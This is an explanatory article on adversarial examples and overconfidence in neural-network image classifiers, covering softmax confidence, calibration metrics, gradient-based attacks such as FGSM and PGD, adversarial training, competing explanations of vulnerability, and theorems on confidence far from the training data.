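# Adversarial examples and overconfidence in neural networks

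## What confidence means and which inputs are at issue

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label with a probability for that label. Two kinds of input can make the label wrong while the probability stays close to 100%. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the network err, usually by an amount too small for a person to notice. An off-distribution input is one that the process behind the training data would almost never produce, such as television static or a chest X-ray shown to a network trained only on animals. Errors made with high confidence are worse than those made with low confidence, because low confidence can trigger a check. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely on its other sensors for braking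 when its obstacle detector has low confidence. If the detector is wrong with 99% confidence, the car has no reason to switch to those sensors.

Research on small perturbations began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found one every time, hard to see by eye, and coined the name "adversarial examples" for the altered images. Some of these images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely separate images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, reported a result they called related. They produced pictures in which no human could recognise anything, but which networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99%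 confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a single cause for both phenomena. Researchers then came to study the two separately. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set out standard tests for detecting foreign inputs but left adversarial ones to a separate paper.

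### From scores to confidence

A classifier with K classes ends in K raw scores, one per class, which go by the name of logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. For three classes with logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the confidence is 93.6%.

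Adding 10 to every logit gives (14, 11, 10) but leaves the confidence at 93.6%, because each exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Subtracting 10 does not change the confidence either. The softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. If a logit is read as the amount of evidence for a class, an input with logits (−6, −9, −10) has hardly any evidence for any class, yet it gets the same confidence as an input with logits (14, 11, 10).

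Confidence depends strongly on the differences between the logits. Doubling the original logits to (8, 2, 0) raises it from 93.6% to 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point to the rapid growth of the exponential function in softmax as the reason its outputs so often look certain and are rarely uniform on a foreign input. The probabilities must sum to one, and an ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", so with three classes the confidence cannot fall below a third. The least confident output is the uniform distribution, which also has the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

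### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Formally, Guo and colleagues require that the probability of a correct answer, given confidence p, equal p for every p between 0 and 1. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, so the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n test predictions by confidence into M bins of equal width, computes the accuracy and the mean confidence within each bin B_m, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

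ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, while the other 400 have a mean confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

With 15 bins, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a much older and smaller design, had an ECE of 4.85% on the same images. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the confidence. They recommend temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant T fitted on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits (4, 1, 0) become (2,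 0.5, 0) and the confidence drops from 93.6% to 73.6%. The order of the classes stays the same, so no label changes. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the deep network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

The finding describes newer image models less well. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that its current-generation models tend to be underconfident on familiar data and move only slightly towards overconfidence when the data shift. Older models went from overconfidence to extreme overconfidence under the same shifts. Dataset shift remains a problem, though. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), for which the researchers trained 420 models, still starts from the premise that it is a prominent difficulty for calibration.

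Good calibration does not imply low confidence on foreign inputs. Calibration is an average over some population of inputs, and Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same one. A classifier of cats and dogs could have an ECE of zero and still call an airplane a dog at 99%, because the average includes no airplanes. Calibration also presupposes that a right answer exists. Both available answers are wrong for the airplane, so the calibrated confidence would be 0%, but a two-class softmax always gives its top class at least 50%. On such an input, the output should instead be close to uniform, or at least clearly less confident than on cats and dogs. The progress in *Beyond Overconfidence* concerns shifted images that still have a correct label, so it is little evidence of how classifiers behave on static.

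Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, draw the same distinction between uncertainty about which known label to assign and uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns whatever features distinguish them, and an airplane may happen to have some of those features, so the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog. Conversely, an input from the training distribution can receive low confidence because it is ambiguous between two known labels.

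### The kinds of input

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attack may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Under the max norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The same ε therefore allows much larger changes to an image under the max norm. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, consists of 3,072 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 0.1 permits a Euclidean change of up to 5.5.

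For an image x and a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r, in the Euclidean norm, that made the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the maximum size of the change, ε, in advance and tested how much damage a change within that limit could do, using a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The core definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, a small distance in some norm from a real one, that someone has crafted to get a wrong output.

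Changes optimised to fool a network are much more effective than random noise. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, and about half of them still received the right label. Their optimised changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.06 but reduced accuracy to zero.

Whether an input is off-distribution depends on the training set. Images of house numbers, for example, are off-distribution for a network trained only on CIFAR-10, but not for one trained on house numbers. Li and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, which changes an input's appearance but not its label (as in a cartoon of a cat), from semantic shift, which introduces a class the network has no label for. They also note that researchers commonly divide semantic shift into near and far cases, according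 to how closely the new class resembles the training classes.

Rubbish examples are inputs that people would judge to belong to none of the classes. The term comes from the appendix of a paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, who had in mind degenerate inputs such as random noise and wanted a classifier to assign them a nearly uniform distribution over the classes. A rubbish example that gets a confident label is called a fooling example, after the "fooling images" of Nguyen and colleagues. An input can be off-distribution without being rubbish, such as a cartoon cat that people still recognise as a cat.

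All of these inputs can be classified by how far they lie from the training data and by whether someone searched for them or they arose by themselves. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured all four combinations on the same classifiers. (The units in a ReLU network output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged.) The figures below are the average confidence of their normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier on each group of inputs.

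| | Arose by itself | Someone searched for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the training data** | Ordinary test photographs: 94.9% | Adversarial examples: 100.0% |
| **Far from the training data** | House numbers: 80.0%; smoothed noise: 82.5% | Noise altered to raise the confidence: 100.0% |

Searching raised confidence to the maximum in both rows, while distance alone lowered it, but not nearly enough. The max-norm budgets were generous, at 0.1 for the adversarial examples (about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) and 0.3 for the altered noise.

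Results in the lower left cell vary considerably between experiments. Hein and colleagues' MNIST classifier had an average confidence of only 46.3% on their smoothed noise, while Hendrycks and Gimpel's had 91% on unsmoothed Gaussian noise. The networks and the noise both differed, so a single figure for "confidence on noise" means little. The upper left cell also includes confident errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their classifiers had a mean confidence of 86% on the ordinary MNIST test images they got wrong, and 80% on those from CIFAR-10.

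Distance in the table means distance in pixels, not how improbable an image is. An adversarial example may be very close to a real photograph and still be an image that no camera would produce. Many researchers think of natural images as filling only a thin region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. Hein and colleagues therefore regard adversarial examples as typically off the manifold, and so off-distribution, despite the short distance.

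### How to measure detection

The averages in the table are mean maximum confidence (MMC), which is the largest softmax probability for each input, averaged over the set. Lower MMC is better on foreign inputs, but it does not show by itself whether those inputs could be filtered out, because that also depends on the network's confidence on familiar inputs. The simplest filter, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold. Accuracy is a poor measure of such a filter because, if 99 inputs in 100 are familiar, a filter that accepts everything is 99% accurate.

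The usual measure of such a filter is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the filter accepts (the true-positive rate) against the share of foreign inputs that it accepts (the false-positive rate) as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random foreign one. If three familiar images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 and two foreign ones score 0.97 and 0.50, the familiar image scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to pick out dogs by their distance from the training images in the network's internal features. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above guessing, because the training had not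 required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

A classifier can be highly confident on noise (a high MMC) and still separate it well from real inputs (a high AUROC). The digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel gave uniform noise an average confidence of 83%, but the AUROC was 99% because real digits nearly always scored even higher. An AUROC far below 50% means that the ranking is reversed. For the altered noise in the table, the AUROC was 3.5%, so the noise nearly always received more confidence than a real photograph did.

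A filter can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless, so many papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate. This is the share of foreign inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let through 95% of familiar inputs. For the house numbers in the table, the AUROC was 85.0%, but 78.3% of them passed at this threshold. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, report a less extreme case, with a CIFAR-10 classifier and foreign images cropped from a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The confidence baseline reached an AUROC of 95.3% and let through 34.7% of the foreign images. Their method, ODIN, cut that to 4.3%. It changes each input slightly to raise the classifier's confidence and applies a very high temperature, 1,000 in one of their main comparisons. At that temperature,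 the logits (4, 1, 0) would give a confidence of 33.4%, which is worthless as a probability, but filtering depends only on how inputs rank against each other.

Conversely, a classifier that put 80% on every answer and was right 80% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Language models show milder versions of this. *CALIBER* (2026) compares several methods for training language models to give trustworthy confidence, using both ECE and the AUROC for predicting the model's own errors from its confidence. On SimpleQA, the question set furthest from the training data, a rival method called DCPO-lite had the lower ECE, while the paper's own method had the higher AUROC. On GPQA and TriviaQA, the paper's method was better calibrated, but its rivals were sometimes slightly better at predicting errors.

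## How small changes to an input produce confident errors

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. The output of a linear function with many inputs can change a lot when every input changes a little. Earlier explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks and held that wrong answers sat in tiny pockets scattered among the right ones.

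### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier that separates two classes multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products to get a score s. A positive score means class A, and a negative one means class B. The score is the difference between the two logits, so the softmax gives the winning class a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−|s|)).

Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most ε and wants to lower the score. The best strategy is to subtract ε wherever the weight is positive and add ε wherever it is negative. Every change then lowers the score by ε times the size of the corresponding weight. If m is the mean size of a weight, ignoring signs, the total is

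change in score = −ε · m · n

In the max norm, this perturbation has size ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the mean weight size is 0.01 and each value shifts by ε = 1/255, or one brightness step, in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. An image that started at +2, with 88% confidence in the right class, ends at −3.9, with 98% confidence in the wrong one, although no person could see the change.

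Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out. Their typical total grows only with the square root of n, and is about 0.015 if all the weights are equally large. The signed change therefore has nearly 400 times the effect, which is why optimised changes do much more damage than noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a logistic regression, a linear model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with 1.6% error. Changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%. That is a large change, but these digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them.

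*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) repeats Tanay and Griffin's good objection to this account, which is that the scores of unaltered images also grow with n. The example above assumed a starting score of +2. If the two classes differed by 0.5 in every pixel and the weights followed that difference, their scores would be about 750 apart, and a shift of 5.9 would hardly matter. Linearity and many inputs are therefore not enough. The classifier must also put much of its weight on patterns in which the classes barely differ, and the linear account does not explain why training would produce such weights.

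### Finding the harmful direction in a network

A deep network has no single set of weights that acts on the pixels, but it is often close to linear around a given image. Its designers wanted this, because nearly linear units such as ReLUs are easier to train. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels can then take the place of the weights. The loss, J, is the quantity that training reduces, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The fast gradient sign method has three steps:

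1. Run the network on the image x and compute the loss for the correct label y.
2. Work backwards through the network to find, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

In symbols, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

For the logistic regression, this is exactly the worst change within the budget. For a deep network it is only an approximation, but it was good enough to cause errors in the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in 2014. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% and gave the incorrect labels an average probability of 96.6%.

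They also tried adversarial training, which uses the worst perturbed inputs that an attack can find within the budget. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from attacked ones, which they regenerated as the network changed. The error on attacked MNIST images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size was almost useless, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained networks didn't help much either, with an error of 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve together. Averaging should have removed more of the errors if they came from quirks of individual networks.

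The weakness of the one-step attack is that it relies on the gradient at the original image, although the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes it after every small step. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. Under the max norm, Π just clips each pixel value that has strayed too far. Take a pixel with an original brightness of 100, a budget of 8 steps and an α of 2. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which Π cuts back to 108. A targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising it for the right one.

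Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the basis of adversarial training. Their objective is to find the network parameters θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each training step, projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss, and an ordinary update then lowers the loss on the perturbed image. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" justifies this with Danskin's theorem. Under this theorem, the gradient at the true worst case gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, because the theorem requires a continuously differentiable loss, which ReLU networks do not have, and PGD may miss the true worst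 case.

PGD training held up better than competing defences, but only against the changes used in training. Galloway and colleagues added one constant to every pixel, which mostly alters the background brightness, and made some of these shifts larger than the training budget allowed. They report that PGD-trained networks did worse on the shifted images than an undefended or well-regularised network, though people have no trouble recognising them.

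### Confidence depends on where the attack stops

In the linear example, the same attack can produce any level of confidence, depending on how much it changes the input. The table shows this for the image that started with a score of +2.

| Change per value, in brightness steps | Score | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | Right | 88% |
| 0.34 | 0.0 | Tie | 50% |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | Wrong | 72% |
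| 1 | −3.9 | Wrong | 98% |
| 2 | −9.8 | Wrong | Over 99.99% |

An attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues' did, can stop at the decision boundary. Two classes tie there, so neither can have more than 50% confidence, however many classes there are. An attack that keeps raising the loss until the change reaches its maximum allowed size goes well past the boundary, and confidence in the wrong class rises with every step. Goodfellow and colleagues traced this on a real network by moving an image of a 4 along the gradient-sign direction. As the size of the change, ε, grew, the logits changed almost linearly and the predictions became extreme. The wrong labels stayed stable over a wide range of ε.

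Measured confidence on adversarial examples therefore depends on the attack as much as on the network. For example, the average of 100.0% that Hein and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 is probably so high largely because the attack could change pixel values by up to about 25 brightness steps.

A network with lower confidence is not necessarily harder to fool. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would halve the score of −3.9 and cut the confidence from 98% to 88%, but the label would still be wrong, and the attack would need the same change to reach the boundary. Galloway and colleagues nevertheless treat overconfidence as a sign of vulnerability, and the two are associated. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that robust networks are typically 60–70% confident on CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while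 standard networks are often at least 95% confident. Temperature scaling lowers confidence without making a network more robust, which suggests that the robust networks' lower confidence is a by-product of whatever makes them robust.

### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks rely on patterns that tiny changes can reverse, because those patterns help to classify ordinary images. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026)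 adds that people generally cannot recognise such features, which look like noise when isolated.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They used PGD to alter each training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a picture of a dog altered so that the network classified it as a cat was labelled "cat". Most of the resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 62.0% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

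A stricter version always moves each class to the next one on the list, so every altered dog is labeled "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would call every real dog a frog and score close to zero. Crawford and colleagues' network got 33.4% right, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real photographs.

This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile features. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even research groups that began as sceptics replicated and extended the experiments. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a set of ordinary test images on which robust networks outperform standard ones, because fragile features mislead the standard networks without any attack.

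However, this account does not cover every adversarial example. In a reply to the 2019 paper, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiments with such images, accuracy on the real test set fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. The perturbations apparently contained no usable information about the classes. Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs, meaning weaknesses specific to one set of trained weights. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the original label of about 86% of these bugs, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label about 95% of the time.

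To estimate how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the network from different random starts and measured how much each attack changed the copies' average output. On their scale, 1 is a change as large as the usual difference between real images of the two classes. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1 and so looked like bugs, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. At the budgets that researchers usually test, then, most attacks exploit something that the copies share. This could be a property of the data, but the copies may also share ways of storing what they have learned.

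### Interference between features that share dimensions

The rival explanation starts from how networks store features. A layer with d units has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that it packs them in anyway, as directions that overlap slightly. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i (of length 1), then reading off feature j gives

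a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j)

where the sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs, most features are inactive and the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many at once, in combinations that natural images never produce. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "truck" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds a full unit to "truck". This is the arithmetic of the linear account again, with features in place of pixels.

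*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that interference between features may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The networks represented more features when each feature was rarer in the training data, and their vulnerability to adversarial examples closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced that number.

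Their evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is weaker. They could not control superposition there or measure it directly, so they used sparse autoencoders as a proxy. These try to break a layer's activity down into a small number of features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, and they took this result as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer, PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, objects that this kind of proxy has untested confounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that methods of the same family can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

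In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make the more modest and better-supported claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but that other things can cause it too. They built a small classification task with more classes than hidden dimensions and derived the best possible attack from the overlaps between classes. The attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the derived attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the network as many hidden dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

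The toy task also gave a different explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the training data had no correlations between features, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Transfer therefore doesn't prove that a perturbation contains a predictive feature of the data.

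They also tested vision transformers, inserting a narrow layer before the final classification. An attack that changed a prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", and they used the overlaps between classes in the final layer to predict these side effects. With only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the networks classified just 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, so the overlaps explained little in the more accurate networks. The exception was strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Even without a narrow layer, it compressed the networks into fewer effective dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

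The two explanations may be compatible, since one concerns which patterns in the data a network learns and the other how it stores them. Elimadi (2026) tries to combine them in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for the fragile kind. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70, which left fewer features to store and so reduced superposition. His settings made this result almost inevitable, though, because the attack budget works out at roughly 1 or more, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could swamp it completely. It remains unknown whether real image networks also become robust by dropping fragile features.

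Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the confidence passed 90%. On CIFAR-10, the samples from a standard network varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in about 10. They inferred that each class fills nearly all of image space, so every image lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, as the researchers had predicted.

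This is harder to treat as a separate cause. In the linear example, the images classified with over 90% confidence are all those on one side of a plane, a region that already has full dimension. The sampling method also tends to produce a high dimension count, because when noise needs only a slight change to be classified confidently, the resulting samples are almost as varied as the original noise.

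### How vulnerable current models are

Crawford and colleagues' figures for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 show what adversarial training achieves and where it stops working. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The attack here is 100-step PGD with a max-norm limit on the size of the perturbation.

| Training | No attack | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
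|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

Standard training still gives almost no protection against adversarial examples, more than a decade after the first attacks. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs by about six points, but it helps a great deal against perturbations of up to 8/255, the usual limit in CIFAR-10 tests. Most of that benefit is gone at twice the limit.

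The strongest defended networks do somewhat better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with a fixed set of strong attacks called AutoAttack. Of the networks Salvatore and colleagues took from it, a standard one had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255, and one of the most robust had 71.07%. Even that network fails on more than a quarter of images, though the task has only ten classes. These scores are upper limits, because a better attack could find errors that AutoAttack misses.

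Training on images with captions instead of fixed labels does not seem to remove the problem. CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, scores how well an image matches a text. Real photographs usually score around 0.3 against a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores around 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues optimised noise until it scored 0.6 against prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom". Using a string of random letters as the prompt worked just as well. The optimised images still looked like noise to people, and they varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. This is evidence that noise can easily get a high score from CLIP, but only indirect evidence about small changes to photographs.

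## Why confidence can rise with distance from the training data

The near-linear behaviour that lets many small changes add up can also raise confidence far from the training data. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves further in the same direction, and a larger score means higher confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that linear models therefore make more extreme predictions far from the data than close to it. Hein and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks of any depth, moving an input far enough in almost any direction brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

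### The theorem for ReLU networks

A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero. For all inputs that switch the same units on and off, the whole network therefore reduces to a single affine function, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

f(x) = Vx + a

V has one row for each class, and a has one constant for each class. These inputs form a flat-sided region, and a network with finitely many units has finitely many such regions. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling do not change this, so the theorem covers many standard image classifiers. The proof has three steps:

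1. Multiply an input x by a growing factor t, so that it moves along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can never return to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must end up in one of them for good.
2. In that region, the logit of class k is t(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. If k is the class with the largest v_k · x, its lead over another class j is t(v_k − v_j) · x + a_k − a_j, which grows linearly with t.
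3. The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. As every gap grows without limit, the confidence in class k tends to 1.

The second step fails if two classes tie for the largest product. The theorem therefore requires that no region's matrix V have two identical rows. When the rows differ, ties occur only in exceptional directions, so the result holds for almost every direction but not all. If two rows were identical, the gap between their logits would stay the same however far the input moved, and the two classes could keep sharing the probability. This happens, for example, in a region where every ReLU in a layer outputs zero, because the logits are then constant. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, and they leave open how training could enforce identical rows.

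If a two-class network has a single input x and the gap between its logits is x + 1 for all positive x, its confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−(x + 1))). That is 88.1% at x = 1, 99.75% at x = 5 and 99.998% at x = 10. Temperature scaling divides the gap by T, so the gap grows more slowly but still without limit.

| x | No scaling | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 99.75% | 95.3% | 64.6% |
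| 10 | 99.998% | 99.6% | 75.0% |
| 109 | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% | 99.998% |

At a temperature of T = 10, the input has to reach 109 instead of 10 to get the same 99.998% confidence. No fixed temperature stops confidence from approaching 100% as the input grows, and a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs will not catch these inputs either.

### How far is far enough

The theorem doesn't specify how far from the training data confidence becomes high, so Hein and colleagues measured it. For each of 10,000 images of uniform noise, they found the smallest scaling factor that made the classifier 99.9% confident. For normally trained networks, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on house numbers. Training on worst-case noise raised the CIFAR-10 factor to 45.3, but it cannot stop confidence from approaching 100% as the factor grows.

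Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of at most 55.4, the length of an all-white picture. Uniform noise typically has a length of about 32, and multiplying it by 8.1 gives about 259. The theorem requires inputs that can be scaled without limit, so it does not strictly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. A program could also reject pixel values outside the valid range.

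Classifiers can also be overconfident on inputs whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1. When the researchers reduced every value above 1 to 1, the normally trained networks were still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 inputs and 98.7% of the MNIST inputs. At a factor of 8.1, this clipping sets about 88% of the values to 1, so the images are typically nearly white with darker specks. The high confidence on these valid images is an experimental finding and does not follow from the theorem.

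The theorem also doesn't describe how confidence changes at intermediate distances. A ray can cross several regions and decision boundaries first, and confidence can fall before it rises. The same CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, was less confident on smoothed noise than on test photographs. The theorem does show that a ReLU network's confidence won't become low by itself once the input is far enough away. It doesn't explain why that classifier is so confident on house numbers, or why a change of a few brightness steps can make it misclassify an image.

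### Radial basis function networks

A different kind of network does become unsure far from its training data. A radial basis function network, or RBF network, scores an input by how close it is to certain stored points. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, the stored points are the training inputs x_l, and the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

where γ controls how quickly the influence of a point fades with distance. Far from every training point, all the exponentials are close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and the softmax is nearly uniform.

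Their second theorem gives a distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, K the number of classes, and A the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class gets a probability within η of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kη) )

For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 is enough to put every class's probability between 9% and 11%. If A is a hundred times larger, the required distance rises only to 3.40.

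Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow RBF network on MNIST in 2014. When the fast gradient sign method perturbed the digits, with a maximum change of 0.25 per pixel, the network misclassified 55.4% of them. Its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Under the same attack, their maxout network's confidence in its mistakes stayed very high. The two networks' confidence scores are not on the same scale. The highest probability in a ten-class softmax can't be below 10%, so the RBF network's class scores evidently did not have to sum to one. Still, the fall from 60.6% to 1.2% is large enough for a confidence threshold to be useful. The RBF network also gave no class a score above 50% on any of 10,000 images of Gaussian noise.

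This test favoured the RBF network, though, because the attack took a single step and did not search for inputs that the network would assign to the wrong class with high confidence. Such inputs lie near the stored points of that class, and a strong enough attack could move an input towards them.

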